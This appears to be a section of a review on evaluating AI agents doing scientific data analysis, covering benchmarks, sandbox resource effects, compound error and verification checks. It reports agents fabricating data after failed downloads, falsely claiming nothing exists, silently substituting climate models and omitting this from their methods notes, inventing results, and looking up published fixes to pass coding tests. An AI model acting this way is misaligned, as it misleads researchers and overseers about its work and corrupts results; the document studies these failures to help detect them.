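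Kuznetsov and colleagues list 28 real incidents from four systems that their group built for climate and environmental data. When a download failed, agents sometimes filled variables with random numbers and named the variables after climate-model output. A changed dependency broke a literature search, and the affected sessions reported that no relevant documents existed. One tool stored downloaded files without recording which months they covered, so a later request for the whole year returned only June to August. In another case, researchers had picked three high-resolution climate models because they represent mountains well. A later session swapped them for coarser versions and presented the result as the original selection. The incidents aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such faults happen.

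*SilentProbe* (2026) studied online services that agents use as tools. In 94 runs, the last response from the service was empty. Agents tried a different search term in only 11 of these runs, and none of those 11 found any data, because the agents were guessing at a vocabulary the service had never shown them. Most final answers included some caution, but 41% of the failures led to a false statement that something did not exist, and 12% led to an invented figure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, also found that tools returned incomplete results more often than no results, and that misreading by the agent was a less common problem. Tools that report how much of a request they fulfilled would therefore help.

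### BixBench and BixBench3

The first BixBench, from 2025, tested agents on questions that each required a short analysis of biological data sets. By September 2026, the multi-agent system in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) had answered 82.4% of them correctly, but such short questions don't test whether an agent can carry out a whole study.

*BixBench3*, which the company Edison Scientific published in August 2026, tests whether contained agents produce correct analyses. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published biology paper. The agent gets the raw data, 67 GB on average, with a research objective and instructions on which tools, settings and comparisons to use. It must reproduce between 4 and 14 of the paper's result files, such as count matrices or tables of genes that differ in activity. The 20 tasks include 138 of these files in total.

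The agent works in a Docker container on a virtual machine with 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and no graphics card, for up to 24 hours. The data folder is read-only, so the agent must copy a file elsewhere before changing it. An allowlist lets it install packages from the main registries. For anything else on the web, the agent submits an address and a reason to a language model, which approves software, documentation and reference genomes but refuses the original paper and its processed data, because those contain the answers.

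A program then compares each file with the published version. For a count matrix, it multiplies three scores: how well the agent recovered the genes, how well it recovered the samples and how closely the counts agree. An agent that scores 0.93 on all three gets 0.80, which is just enough to pass. The measure of agreement penalises counts that are all too high by the same factor, which would not lower an ordinary correlation. A task's score is the share of its files that pass.

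Edison set the pass mark at 0.80 after experts rated 25 files. Files that kept the main biological meaning of the original scored 0.80 on average, so some files the experts accepted probably fall below the mark. The results may therefore understate how often agents get the biology right.

GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, closely followed by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.00. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, largely because it did not follow the required file format in three tasks, for example by using its own column names. Without those tasks, it would have come second. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the top score is probably out of date.

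Agents had the most trouble with large data sets. The average score was 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 for those with more than 100 GB. The number of steps from the raw data had a less consistent effect. Files made directly from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files one step further on passed 44%, and later files passed 24%.

A language model read the log of every attempt and labelled what had gone wrong. Stopping early and repeating the same failing command were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. Software that the agent never got working, incomplete data, and invented or placeholder results were also more common in those attempts. Wrong settings were less common, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

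How often agents invent results depends heavily on the model. In *OmicsBench* (2026), another test of study-sized biological analyses, synthetic or placeholder output made up 20% of the failures for Grok 4.3 and at most 7% for any other model. The most common failure for every model was submitting far more or far fewer results than the task required. A researcher who expected 200 genes is more likely to notice a list of 2,000 than an invented value.

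BixBench3 tests whether an agent can carry out a given method, not whether it can choose a good one. If the original analysis contains a mistake, an agent that avoids it loses marks.

### CODA-Bench

*CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, June 2026) uses a much smaller sandbox, with 4 GB of memory, two processor cores and a limit of ten minutes per task. Its 1,009 questions are based on analyses from Kaggle, a site where people share data and code. The agent gets a question and a read-only collection of 980 files on average, and has to work out which ones it needs.

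The best system, which used GPT-5.5, answered 61.1% of the questions. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right data. On a set of 119 harder questions, telling another GPT-5.5 system which files to use raised its score from 44.5% to 68.9%.

Accuracy fell almost to zero in several subject areas with more than 8 GB of data. Large files are difficult to load with 4 GB of memory, but larger collections may also be harder to search. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the memory limit, so their test can't separate the two effects.

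Crashes, time-outs and missing dependencies accounted for only 6.5% of GPT-5.5's failures and 12.6% of Kimi K2.6's in a sample of 200 wrong answers. Most of the other failures came from using the wrong data or from faulty analysis code, which often ran without an error.

In one case, the agent had to add up three air pollutants and compare two years. Some measurements of one pollutant were missing, and a setting in the agent's code counted them as zero. The agent concluded that pollution had doubled, but the reference solution gave a factor of 2.8, which rounds to 3. The environment had worked correctly, and more memory or time would not have helped.

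CODA-Bench has enough questions for fairly precise comparisons between systems, and it tests whether an agent recognises relevant data. But an agent that can answer a short question in ten minutes may still fail at a week-long study. BixBench3 is closer to such a study, although its 20 tasks are too few to support firm conclusions about any one field. The hospital researcher knows which files hold her counts, so BixBench3 is the better guide for her. CODA-Bench is also useful for a laboratory with a disk full of poorly labelled old data.

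### Changing only the environment

Both tests used a single configuration, so neither shows how much the environment affects the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones.

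A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic at first set both to the amount that the test specified, leaving no headroom, so even a brief peak in memory use killed the container. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting and 0.5% without limits.

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources made the test more stable but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more than that, agents began to solve tasks by using large packages and memory-intensive programs that had not fitted before. In one statistics task, some models started by installing the usual Python data packages and ran out of memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves, which needs far less memory. A sandbox with little memory therefore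 favours models that write the mathematics themselves, even if installing the packages would serve a researcher better.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a similar experiment that removed both memory and time limits. Of the 13 models tested both ways, Claude Sonnet 4.0 gained 0.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 11.9. GPT-5.2 was about a point behind Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and eight points ahead without them, so the limits can change which model scores higher. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed package downloads, which left the agents less time for their work.

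A time limit can also make a good model look weak if its provider's servers are slow. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, gave agents one hour for each research problem in physics, astronomy or neuroscience, including any time spent waiting for the provider's servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the limit in 41.7% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 5.6%.

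Network access can raise an agent's score by letting it look up the answers. Cursor, the company behind the coding agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the published fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that hiding the later history alone lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by nearly seven points but made little difference to most models. The answer to a scientific test is often in the original paper, which is why BixBench3 needs its web rules and why Avanesyan and colleagues turned the network off.

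Some differences in scores are due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding test and found that a score based on a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised scores on SWE-bench, another coding test, by 1.54 points. Measuring so small an effect took ten attempts at each of 227 problems.

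All the experiments that changed the environment used programming or command-line tasks. A biological analysis that loads a genome index is probably more sensitive to memory than most of those tasks. A laboratory can check its own set-up by rerunning a finished analysis under its normal limits and with three times the memory. If the analysis succeeds more often with the extra memory, the limits are too tight.

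### Twenty steps at 98%

If an analysis has twenty steps, each correct 98% of the time, and errors occur independently, the chance that every step is correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one in three such analyses would contain at least one error.

Steps fail independently when a failure in one makes a failure in any other neither more nor less likely, which is rarely true in a sandbox. In an analysis with twenty steps, each 98% reliable, the chance that the whole analysis is correct depends on how failures overlap. If the only problem is a missing reference file that spoils all twenty steps in 2% of analyses, 98% of analyses are correct. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail in the same analysis, 60% are correct. The average reliability of a step is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the whole analysis unless one also knows whether failures share a cause.

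Checks between steps greatly reduce the number of wrong results that go unnoticed. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of failures and never rejects correct work, and the analysis stops whenever a check finds a failure. About 67% of analyses are still correct, but about 28% now stop with a visible error, and the share that give a wrong result without warning falls from 33% to about 6%.

If the agent instead repeats the failed step, again with a 98% chance of success, about 92% of analyses are correct. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. If R ran out of memory, it will run out again until somebody changes the limit or the method, and an agent that keeps retrying gets stuck in a loop like those seen in BixBench3.

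### Checks that catch silent errors

Recording provenance means keeping the inputs, commands, software versions and outputs behind each result. *BixBench3* requires agents to write a methods file that discloses any substitutions, failed commands and skipped steps. The file is useful, but its accuracy depends on the agent's honesty. In the case of the coarser climate models, the agent mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes but left out the most important one. A log that the harness keeps is more trustworthy because the agent doesn't choose what goes into it.

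Software can also check an agent's new steps against a record of its earlier ones. RADAR, the system presented in *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), stores each operation's inputs and outputs. If the agent has listed every value in a country column and found only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". If the agent has seen only part of the column, RADAR allows the filter, because the value might appear in the rest.

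RADAR gave normal-looking wrong answers on 289 of 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, an earlier system that used the same language model. Errors in combining or reshaping tables fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the answers delivered, but errors in choosing the data or the scope of the question fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. In the hospital, such a system could catch a merge that loses a patient but still compare different patients from the ones the researcher meant.

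Simple rules for checking the record are easier to fool. The detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) checks only whether an agent used the tools its task required, so an agent that applies the right tool to the wrong document passes. The detector caught every failure the researchers planted, but they had planted those failures by removing the required tools.

Rerunning the final script in a fresh environment takes little effort and catches different faults. The script fails if it relies on a variable left over from an earlier step or on a package that nobody recorded. Rerunning it also exposes reported numbers that no code produced. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce physics papers, and *DSAEval* (2026), a test of data analysis, both report cases in which agents presented plausible results they had never computed.

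Many agents leave nothing that can be rerun. Avanesyan and colleagues required a working command and all the files needed to reproduce each result, and 64 of the 232 runs with a recorded verdict failed this requirement. The rerun should also start without old downloads, or it may read the same incomplete file again. Even a clean rerun won't reveal a wrong statistical method, because the script will give the same wrong answer every time.

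Known-answer tests can catch a wrong method. Avanesyan and colleagues supply two solutions for each problem, one that uses no specialist knowledge and one that follows a published method, and score both on data withheld from the agent. One problem is to recognise autism from brain scans. A program that has learned to recognise the scanner rather than autism looks accurate until it is tested on scans from a new site.

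The hospital can similarly add a known difference to a few genes in simulated counts and check that the agent's script finds it. In the real data, genes on the Y chromosome should be active in men's samples and not in women's, so a mismatch with the patient file suggests swapped labels. Such tests only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of, but they can be very simple. For about fourteen months, a climate service that Kuznetsov and colleagues helped build answered questions about the Western Hemisphere with temperatures from the wrong continent. One query about a city with a known climate would probably have revealed the error.

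Building tested methods into the agent's tools is even more efficient. In the river basin study, restricting models to expert-validated tools raised their first-attempt success rate from about 5% to 82%. The study had only seven tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is large enough to take seriously.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer is the easiest remedy but the least dependable. DS-STAR repeatedly checked its work with a language model, yet 405 (70%) of its 580 runs that scored zero still delivered a normal-looking answer. A model may also produce a plausible explanation for an error. The climate service that gave temperatures from the wrong continent also swapped latitude and longitude in its local species lookups for more than two years. When this produced a deep-sea fish for a question about an inland garden, the language model treated the fish as evidence that the sea was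 near.

Review works better when the reviewer can test the result instead of only reading it. In an audit that deliberately tried to break their tools, Kuznetsov and colleagues found two faults in how the tools stored data, and they confirmed one by reproducing it numerically. For the hospital, the second agent should have its own sandbox with read-only copies of the original counts and the finished script, but not the first agent's explanation. It should recalculate the results for a few of the most important genes by another method. If the two agents disagree, the researcher knows which results to check, but if they agree she still needs the known-answer tests, because two copies of the same model can make the same mistake.
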